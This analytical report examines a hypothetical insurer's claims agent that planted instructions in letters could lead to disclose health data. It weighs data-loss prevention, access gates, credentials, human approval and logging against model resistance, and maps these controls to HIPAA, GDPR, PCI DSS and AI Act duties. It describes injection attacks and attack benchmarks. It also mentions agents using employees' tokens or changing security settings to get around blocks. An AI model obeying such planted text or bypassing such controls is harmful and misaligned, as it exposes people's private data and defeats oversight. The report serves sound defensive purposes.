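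None of the twenty attacks used to test the gates came from the benchmark's data-theft category, although limits on where data may go should help most against theft. The scoring may also have hidden some of the gates' effect. The judge was told to count a run as compromised if the agent showed any sign of following injected text, even partially, so a run could count as compromised even though a gate had blocked the harmful command.

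INFUSE is therefore good evidence that a gate achieves little when one permitted tool can do almost anything. The claims agent has two narrow tools, and its rules compare a membership number and an address. Giving the agent a shell for flexibility would remove most of that advantage.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. The researchers took 456 combinations of attack and task that had worked through the shell and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since an attack that works once may fail on a second try. GPT-4o-mini also failed at most of its ordinary work in these products, which may explain more of the drop.

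### Data-loss prevention and reworded data

A DLP tool on the mail server is the last automatic check before the father's letter leaves the insurer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals about such tools. Among those who had experienced data loss, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* presents the 16% as a share of all reported detections, which is broader than the Alliance's description. The article also quotes the report as calling DLP mainly a "detection and post-event forensics tool".

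The 16% is a poor measure of how often DLP works, because if a tool blocks a thousand emails in a year and misses one, the one it missed is likely to be the year's most significant incident. The survey was also sponsored by Jazz Security, which calls rule-based DLP "broken" and sells an alternative. It is harder to dismiss the finding that only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools. Without such a report, an organisation can hardly tell whether its rules are working.

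Language models also create a technical problem for these tools. A rule that matches patterns might look for any code from a list of diagnoses. Suppose a member's record contains F32.1, the international code for a moderate depressive episode. The same fact could appear in a letter in several ways:

| Text in the letter | Rule for diagnosis codes | Rule for names of illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| "Diagnosis: F32.1" | Match | No match |
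| "She has had depression since the spring" | No match | Match |
| "She has been very low since the spring and sees someone weekly" | No match | No match |

A program that copies a file keeps such patterns intact, but a language model can remove them without being asked to hide anything, because it writes new sentences. Some DLP tools store digital fingerprints of sensitive passages and look for copies. This helps detect pasted text, but a paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. The insurer could add more words to its list of illnesses, but legitimate decision letters contain those words too.

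Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that DLP developed around people who downloaded information and sent it to outsiders. Agents can connect directly to the data source, so he recommends additional restrictions closer to the data. Hillary Baron of the Cloud Security Alliance called DLP "more relevant than ever" because data now has more ways to leave. Both views are compatible with using DLP for what it does well, such as stopping a spreadsheet of membership numbers from leaving the insurer.

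Newer products are designed to assess what an agent is doing. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes a tool that infers the purpose of the user's task and checks the agent's actions against that purpose and the organisation's policy. It evaluates the whole session as well as each action, so if a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis appear in three separate steps, it can mask one of them so that the three never appear together. Security staff write the policies in ordinary language.

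Such a tool might detect that a letter about physiotherapy costs does not need to name a clinic, which no pattern rule could do. But inferring a purpose is a learned judgement, so a false claim that billing rules require an extra paragraph could also mislead the tool. At the insurer, no employee types a request for each claim, so the tool would have to take the purpose from the insurer's case system. If it inferred the purpose from the claimant's letter instead, the attacker would be supplying the purpose used to judge the attack.

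Help Net Security's article reports the company's announcement and gives no error rates. An insurer could still use such a tool safely by letting it hold or block actions that the fixed rules permit, but not override the rules when they block an action. An attacker who deceived the tool could then do only what the fixed rules already allowed.

### When the enforcement code fails

A rule protects data only while the code that enforces it works. In early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, even for organisations whose DLP policies should have blocked its access to them. Kiteworks blames "a routine model update" and cites the incident as a reason for organisations not to rely on a model's behaviour.

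Microsoft's account is different. Its advisory, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, blames "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* gives the sequence of events:

1. On 3 February Microsoft logged the problem, identified a code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours.
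2. A week later it dated the start of the problem to 21 January.
3. On 19 February it was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers.
4. It later said that it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide.

In this account, the software that should have withheld the labelled emails passed them to the model, which summarised them. The account describes no change to the model, and Kiteworks itself has elsewhere called the fault a coding error. TechInformed notes that the public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't disclose how many customers and emails the defect affected or when it was introduced. Some software update may therefore have caused it, but there is no published evidence that a model update did.

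Microsoft said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact" and that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. That seems right about access, since the emails were the user's own, but "intact" overstates how well the data protection policy was working, because it wasn't being enforced in two folders. A claims handler's Sent Items folder would contain many letters that include diagnoses.

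The incident weakens the claim that infrastructure controls work where models fail, though less than it might seem. When enforcement code breaks, it can fail for every email it should have covered, whereas a model with good resistance fails only occasionally. But engineers could find the defect and fix it for everyone, which nobody can do for a model's tendency to follow instructions. The permissions, a separate control, also kept working and limited the exposure.

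The insurer could detect a fault like this by testing its rules continually. It might put a labelled email containing an invented word in each mail folder and have software ask Copilot about that word every morning. A correct answer would show that the rule had stopped working.

### Excess permissions and IBM's 97%

Most arguments for access control depend on organisations setting permissions narrowly. Teleport (2026), which sells identity software, commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders, and 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same job would. Snowflake's *AI Access Controls* explains how this happens. A financial analyst who is allowed to open customers' transactions asks a chatbot for regional revenue growth. The question needs only totals, but the chatbot inherits all the analyst's permissions, so an injected instruction could make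 it open the transactions too.

Advocates of infrastructure controls can reply that excess access is a failure to use their method. It is also easier to find than a weakness in a model, because staff can list what an account may open and compare it with what the job needs. The reply is sound, but the protection then depends on work that many organisations haven't done.

Vendors often cite a figure from IBM (2025) to show the consequences of weak access restrictions. IBM studied 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group (about 76 of 78 organisations) lacked proper AI access controls. Snowflake presents the figure as a sign that these consequences are already appearing.

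The 97% figure alone doesn't show that these controls prevent AI-related breaches. If 97% of the organisations without such a breach also lacked the controls, having them would have made no visible difference. IBM's announcement doesn't give the rate for that group, which is needed for the comparison.

A partial answer comes from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which covers 602 breached organisations. Roughly one in five had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40% of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If both figures describe the same controls, the missing rate follows:

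```
Lacking controls, all 602 organisations:     60% of 602  =  about 361
Lacking controls, with an AI breach:         92% of 120  =  about 110
Lacking controls, without an AI breach:      361 - 110   =  about 251

251 of the remaining 482 organisations       =  about 52%
```

About 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked controls, compared with about 52% of the others. This difference supports access control better than the widely quoted 97% does, but it doesn't show that the controls prevented breaches. The two questions may have meant different things by "access controls". A company that has just had an AI breach is more likely to judge its controls improper, and one that sets up such controls probably takes other precautions too. All 602 organisations had also been breached in some way, so the sample includes no company that kept its data safe.

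Teleport found that organisations whose AI systems had too many privileges reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that gave AI only the access each task needed. These figures are also self-reported, and companies often discover through an incident that an account had too much access. In Teleport's data, the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones. This may be because confident companies use AI more, and heavier use could also go together with wider permissions.

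Both surveys fit the view that narrow permissions prevent some incidents, but neither measures misuse of access that an agent needs for its task. IBM traces many of the AI-related breaches to compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, all weaknesses that ordinary security work can remove.

### Personal tokens

A control on one route to the data doesn't help if another route is open. NordLayer, the company that reported a coding agent leaking passwords, also described a case in which a personal token provided a way around a blocked connection. A personal token is a key that an online service issues to one user, often so the user's own programs can log in, and anyone who holds it has that user's permissions.

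Suppose the insurer blocks an agent's official connection to a document store, but an employee's token for that store is saved in a settings file on the same computer. Even without an attacker, an employee could give the agent the token to get a job finished, or the agent could find it while trying to complete its task. The store would then accept the login because it is valid and comes from a known employee's account. Help Net Security mentions agents changing security settings to get around a block because they take whatever actions achieve the outcome the user asked for.

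The best response is to check credentials at the database itself. If the member database accepts only the temporary credentials that the case system issues, the agent can't use an employee's token to get in. The insurer can also keep employees' keys off the computer that runs the agent, which is easy for a claims agent and hard for a coding agent working on a programmer's laptop. In Teleport's study, 67% of organisations still relied on static credentials (keys that stay the same for long periods) for their AI systems.

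### Approval fatigue

If no rule can flag the clinic's name as a problem, the insurer might ask an employee to approve every letter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

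In a test described by the developer site Hyrax, people reviewing an agent's commands stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as the session went on.

In these results, a learned filter did far better than people, which is evidence against relying on human approval to catch what an unreliable model gets wrong. However, the results come from the company that makes the filter, and the filter still missed about one command in nine. Someone who could practise against it might find more of the commands it misses, as Nasr and colleagues did with the filters they attacked.

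Advocates of approval can reply that people should be asked fewer, better questions. Hyrax reports that users of the coding agent rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with about 3% of single prompts. Some of those rejections must reflect preference rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. At the insurer, an employee could review each new type of letter before the agent starts using it, then review only letters that depart from the approved form.

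Isolating the agent also reduces the number of approval requests, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", since staff have to configure it for every new capability. A claims agent rarely gains new capabilities, so the insurer would have much less of this work than a software company.

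### Logs that tell only afterwards

A log of the father's case would show one permitted lookup and one permitted email, so it wouldn't alert anyone. Organisations are slow to find breaches of any kind. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that organisations in IBM's latest study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach.

Logs let the insurer work out whose data went where, which it needs to know before it can warn anyone. They are more useful if software compares them with other records, so that the insurer doesn't have to wait for an employee to become suspicious. Every night, a program could compare each letter the agent sent with the records the agent had opened for that case, and list any letter that contains details the decision didn't need.

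The insurer could hold each letter for an hour and run the same check before sending it. Few claimants would mind the delay, and the log would then help to prevent a disclosure as well as explain it. But the program has to recognise an unnecessary detail however the model has worded it. A fixed list of clinics would catch the new clinic's full name, though probably not "the children's centre by the harbour". Catching that would require another language model, which would make some errors of its own.

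## What data-protection rules require an organisation to show

If the claims agent emails a woman's treatment history to her former husband, the insurer will have to explain to a regulator what happened and what protection was in place. Kiteworks claims that only controls enforced at the data, independently of the model, can satisfy HIPAA, PCI DSS and three other sets of US rules. The company sells such controls, and it calls model-level defences "risk reducers, not compliance controls". The legal texts support its claim for some duties and contradict it for others.

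### Access, identity and records under HIPAA

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to electronic health information held by US insurers, hospitals and the companies that process data for them. The text in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, part of an online edition of US federal regulations, dates largely from 2003. Three of its technical safeguards matter most for an agent:

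- **Access control.** Systems must allow access only to "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights".
- **Audit controls.** The organisation must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing health information.
- **Authentication.** The organisation must verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed.

The first of these duties favours Kiteworks. The claims agent is a software program, and the insurer grants its access rights outside the model. A model that has never opened the wrong record can still open one, so its good behaviour doesn't limit its access. However, this duty alone wouldn't rule out the agent's original database account, because the insurer had granted it rights that covered the former wife's record. Other parts of HIPAA deal with granting too much access.

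A model can't meet the audit duty either, because its description of what it did is also generated text and may be wrong. The rule also requires the organisation to review its logs regularly, so an insurer that stores logs without reviewing them meets only part of the requirement.

The authentication duty applies less clearly to agents. The rule defines authentication as confirming that "a person" is the one claimed, although the duty itself also mentions entities. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent is an entity, but the insurer can avoid the argument by giving the agent its own identity and credentials.

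None of these duties names a technology. Kiteworks lists four components it considers the minimum for an agent to pass an audit: an identity linked to a human authoriser, a policy check on every operation, encryption validated under the US government standard FIPS 140-3, and a tamper-evident log. This list may be good engineering, but it is stricter than the legal minimum. The Security Rule doesn't mention FIPS 140-3, a policy check on every operation or tamper-evident logs. It lists encryption as "addressable", which means the organisation must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it isn't, the organisation must document why and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable.

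If another company hosts the model and receives members' diagnoses, the insurer also needs a written contract in which that company agrees to protect that information. Kiteworks is right that a supplier's security certificate isn't enough to show compliance, because it doesn't cover which records the insurer's own agent can open.

### Where HIPAA leaves room for the model

The Security Rule lets organisations use any security measures that reasonably and appropriately meet its standards. When choosing them, an organisation must consider its size and capabilities, its existing systems, the cost, and the probability and severity of the risks. It must also analyse the risks thoroughly and then reduce them to a reasonable level.

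This last duty calls for a "risk reducer", and the rule does not exclude a safeguard for being probabilistic. The insurer could send its agent a few hundred hostile test letters, record how many succeeded, and use the result in its risk analysis. It could also document that it chose a more resistant model to reduce the risk.

The insurer must also protect against threats and improper disclosures that it can reasonably anticipate. After the published attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, it would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated hidden instructions in a letter. A virus scanner would not be adequate protection against them. The rule's clause on malicious software covers software designed to damage or disrupt, and instructions written in a letter are arguably not software.

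Organisations have to evaluate their security periodically, including when operational changes affect it. After a model update, the insurer has to evaluate the agent as a whole, because the new model might put unnecessary details in letters more often while using only the access it is allowed. Kiteworks advises customers that controls at the data layer need no new tests after an update because the update can't affect them, which is true of a rule that compares two membership numbers.

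The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA and publishes the protocol that its auditors follow. According to HHS, auditors obtain an organisation's written policies on security violations, documents showing that it has put those policies into practice, and records of past violations and how it responded. For safeguards in general, the evidence can include written policies, documentation of technical measures and statements from security officials.

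Written policies are among the first things auditors ask for, and a system prompt could help to show how the insurer applied its policy. Kiteworks overstates this when it says auditors don't evaluate what the model was told to do. A system prompt alone would still fail, because it shows only what the insurer intended, and auditors also want proof of what was done in practice.

### The minimum necessary

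HIPAA's Privacy Rule generally requires organisations to limit their use and disclosure of health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Kiteworks gives the example of an agent that has access to 10,000 patient records but is instructed to read three, and argues that it breaks this rule.

eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* requires an organisation to identify which members of its workforce need access to which categories of information, and to make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* adds that organisations don't have to review each use individually. For example, a hospital's policy may let doctors and nurses open entire medical records as needed.

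The rule therefore doesn't require a technical lock on every record. It also refers to a workforce, and it wasn't written with software that reads letters from strangers in mind. But the insurer can issue a credential for each case at modest cost, so giving one account access to all 2 million records is hard to defend as a reasonable effort. Kiteworks reads the rule more strictly than the text requires, but its practical advice is sound.

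For routine disclosures, an organisation can use a standard protocol that limits what it sends, such as a fixed template for decision letters. Other disclosures need individual review against written criteria, so the insurer should pass unusual requests to an employee instead of leaving them to the agent.

The Privacy Rule also requires an organisation to verify the identity and authority of most people who request health information, if it doesn't already know them. A letter that convinces the agent may not be enough. According to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026), new amendments prohibit unreasonable identity checks that impede people's access to their records, such as requiring an office visit when a remote method is available. The insurer therefore can't compensate for an easily deceived agent by making everyone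 visit an office. Organisations must comply with most of the amendments by 19 July 2027.

One exception to the minimum-necessary standard covers disclosures to the person the information is about. HIPAA usually treats a parent as a young child's representative, so the exception might also cover the letter that tells a father the name of his child's new clinic. A court order or a risk of abuse could change that. Otherwise, the letter could put the mother in danger without breaking this standard, and the insurer would need some other reason to leave out the clinic's name.

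### Proof after a disclosure

The strongest support for infrastructure controls comes from the duties that follow a leak. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a disclosure that HIPAA doesn't permit is presumed to be a breach, with a few exceptions. To rebut the presumption, the insurer must demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised, considering at least these factors:

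- what the information was and how easily it identifies someone;
- who received or used it;
- whether anybody actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

The former husband knows whose history he has, so the insurer would have little argument against notifying the woman. It would have to do so without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The rules count a breach as discovered on the day the insurer would have known about it with reasonable diligence, so an insurer that never reads its logs could miss the deadline before anyone notices the leak.

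The insurer also has to notify everyone whose information it reasonably believes the agent exposed. If the log shows one lookup of record 9082 and one email, the insurer has to notify one person. Without a log, an insurer whose agent could open 2 million records might be unable to rule out many others. If a breach involves 500 or more people, the insurer must notify HHS at the same time as it notifies them, and if it involves more than 500 residents of a single state, the insurer must also notify the media. The insurer has the burden of proving either that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred. A resistant model makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't provide a record of whose data the agent opened.

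The Security Rule counts attempted unauthorised access as a security incident, and requires organisations to document incidents and their outcomes. When the policy engine refuses a lookup of record 9082, the insurer should therefore investigate and record the refusal. It can do so only if its permissions make the lookup unauthorised.

Logs also have limits as evidence. Kiteworks concedes that theft by an authorised agent can look like legitimate work in the audit records, so the insurer might be able to prove which record the agent opened but not that the disclosure was proper.

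### The pending revision

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in January 2025. Mondaq's *HIPAA Security Rule Still on Track for Finalization* described the proposed requirements as prescriptive and expected a final version in May 2026, but that date has passed. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists the revision as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. For now, the existing rule still applies.

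Epstein Becker Green's *HIPAA Security Rule Redline* (2025), which compares the old and new wording, shows that organisations could still use "any reasonable and appropriate security measures" to meet the standards under the proposed revision. Stricter requirements elsewhere in the proposal would narrow that choice, but this clause doesn't exclude defences inside the model, so the revision wouldn't necessarily prove Kiteworks right.

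HHS did finish its separate amendments to the Privacy Rule in November 2026. It had proposed relaxing the minimum-necessary standard for some disclosures that help coordinate a person's care. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, HHS dropped this proposal because commenters persuaded it that people would lose confidence in the privacy of their health information.

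The amendments also provide for AI, which HHS calls "super intelligence (SI)", to answer questions about an organisation's privacy notice, as long as people can choose to talk to a knowledgeable employee instead. Answering these questions is far less risky than settling claims, and the condition does not require the AI to resist hostile text.

### Personal data in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data and gives health data extra protection. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Four of the GDPR's duties apply directly to the claims agent.

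The data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. It has no general exception for data sent to the person concerned or to a parent. If the physiotherapy decision doesn't require the clinic's name, including it is hard to justify, even though the father is an authorised recipient. On this point, the GDPR may protect the mother better than HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard does.

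Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. By default, an organisation should process only the data it needs for each specific purpose, and this duty expressly covers how accessible the data is. This is a strong legal argument against an account that can open every member's record, and an instruction in the system prompt does not make those records less accessible.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as possible measures, but doesn't prescribe a design. It also calls for a process for regularly testing whether the measures work, so test results for the insurer's own agent would be relevant evidence, as they would under HIPAA.

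The reference to the state of the art could count against an insurer that ignored how well a model resists planted text. Suppose two models cost about the same, but planted text redirects one fifteen times as often as the other. An insurer that chose the weaker model would have to explain why that choice was appropriate, even if the agent's permissions were excellent.

Article 33 requires an organisation to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell the people affected as well. The disclosure to the former husband would probably meet both tests. Without a usable log, an organisation would find it hard to work out what an agent did within 72 hours.

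The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate their compliance. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. The insurer could therefore have complied even if an injection succeeded. A regulator would probably ask for its risk assessment, access settings, test results and record of the breach, and no single product would supply all of these.

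### Payment-card data

PCI DSS comes closest to supporting Kiteworks' claim, because it is much more specific than HIPAA or the GDPR. Version 4.0.1 requires organisations to give each account, whether used by a person or by software, only the access to card data that its work requires. Access-control systems must refuse any access that the organisation hasn't expressly allowed, as the claims agent's policy does by default.

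Each log entry must record the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, the data or system affected, and whether the action succeeded. Organisations must keep logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available, and must protect them from alteration. An assessor examines the access settings, inspects samples of the logs and interviews staff. Evidence that a model usually ignores hostile instructions would not meet any of these requirements.

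Even PCI DSS has a "customised approach" that lets an organisation meet the objective of many requirements by a different method, if it analyses the risks and an assessor tests the result. An insurer would have difficulty using trained resistance this way, because the objective of an access requirement is to limit what an account can reach, and training doesn't do that.

The standard also requires developers of custom software to guard against injection attacks. Its examples are older attacks such as SQL injection, and it doesn't mention prompt injection, but an assessor might reasonably ask about both. Masking card numbers remains the insurer's simplest protection.

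### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals' health insurance. An agent that settles claims may fall outside that category, depending on what else it does.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and organisations using them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 15 requires cybersecurity measures suited to the risks, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which plausibly include planted instructions. This requirement makes the model's own behaviour part of the legal duty, which suggests that regulators care about more than the controls around the model.

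The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Guidance on agents

HIPAA's Security Rule, the GDPR and PCI DSS don't mention prompt injection, so an organisation has to work out from their general duties what they require of an agent that reads hostile text.

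The most direct official advice discussed so far comes from cybersecurity agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping agents away from sensitive data, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes work. Neither agency enforces data-protection law. In its 2026 notice on agent security, NIST asked industry for information and imposed no duties.

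Such advice can still affect what counts as reasonable. If an insurer read a government warning against giving an agent access to every record and did so anyway, it would find it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

### The claims agent's duties and evidence

The table shows what the insurer could offer as evidence for each main duty, and what would remain unproved.

| Duty | Infrastructure evidence | Model-level evidence | Gap |
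|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to authorised software (HIPAA, PCI DSS) | A credential for one case and the policy that refuses record 9082 | None, because good behaviour doesn't limit access | A permitted lookup may serve an improper purpose |
| Identify whoever seeks access (HIPAA, PCI DSS) | The agent's own identity and signed credential | None | The credential doesn't reveal whose text led to the request |
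| Record and review activity (HIPAA, PCI DSS) | Protected logs and proof that staff review them | A probe's alerts can point reviewers to suspicious letters | An improper letter can look ordinary in the log |
| Use and disclose only necessary data (HIPAA, GDPR) | Masked fields and a fixed letter template | Tests of how often the agent includes unnecessary details | Some claims depend on a sensitive detail |
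| Reduce risk to an appropriate level (HIPAA, GDPR) | Tests showing that the policy blocks forbidden calls | Results of hostile test letters for each model version | These laws set no acceptable attack success rate |
| Notify people of a breach (HIPAA, GDPR) | A list of the records opened and letters sent | Little, though the agent may report something odd | The insurer may never notice a disclosure that used permitted access |

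The first three rows support the vendors' case. To meet duties about access and records, an organisation needs access limits and logs, and training a model provides neither. An organisation that relied only on the model's resistance to deception would have almost nothing to show an auditor about these duties, even if nobody had ever deceived the agent.

The next two rows instead concern whether the insurer handled data appropriately. Even complete infrastructure evidence might not show that the letter should have named the child's clinic. Tests of the agent's letters would at least show whether it rarely includes details that don't belong, and would help the insurer decide whether to send certain claims to an employee.

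A risk assessment always involves probabilities, and one that omitted the model's behaviour would leave out much of the risk. Kiteworks' claim is therefore correct for particular access and logging duties but not for everything HIPAA requires. Vendors could reply that a regulator will give little weight to an attack success rate because a new attack could make it obsolete, which is a fair reason to repeat the tests and not to rely on them alone.

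### The privacy cost of logs

Under HIPAA, health information copied into a log needs the same protection as the original in the main database. Under the GDPR, the insurer must justify collecting the logged data, limit who can read it and delete it when it is no longer needed.

PCI DSS generally prohibits organisations from storing a card's security code after the payment is authorised, even if the code is encrypted. If a claimant writes the code in a letter and the scaffolding saves the agent's whole context, the log alone could breach the standard. The insurer would need software that removes such codes before anything is saved.

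Retention periods also differ. HIPAA requires organisations to keep their security policies and other required documentation for six years, but the Security Rule sets no separate period for raw activity logs. PCI DSS requires at least twelve months of logs. The GDPR sets no fixed period but forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. An insurer that kept the full text of every agent context for six years to comply with HIPAA would be keeping more than the Security Rule expressly requires, and could have trouble justifying this under the GDPR.

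Keeping record numbers in the everyday log and the full text in a separate store meets most of the access and audit duties and makes the retention periods easier to reconcile. The insurer could delete the full text after a few weeks unless it is needed for an investigation. If the insurer discovered a leak after deleting the full text, it would still know which records the agent opened and where the agent sent each email, but might not be able to reconstruct why.
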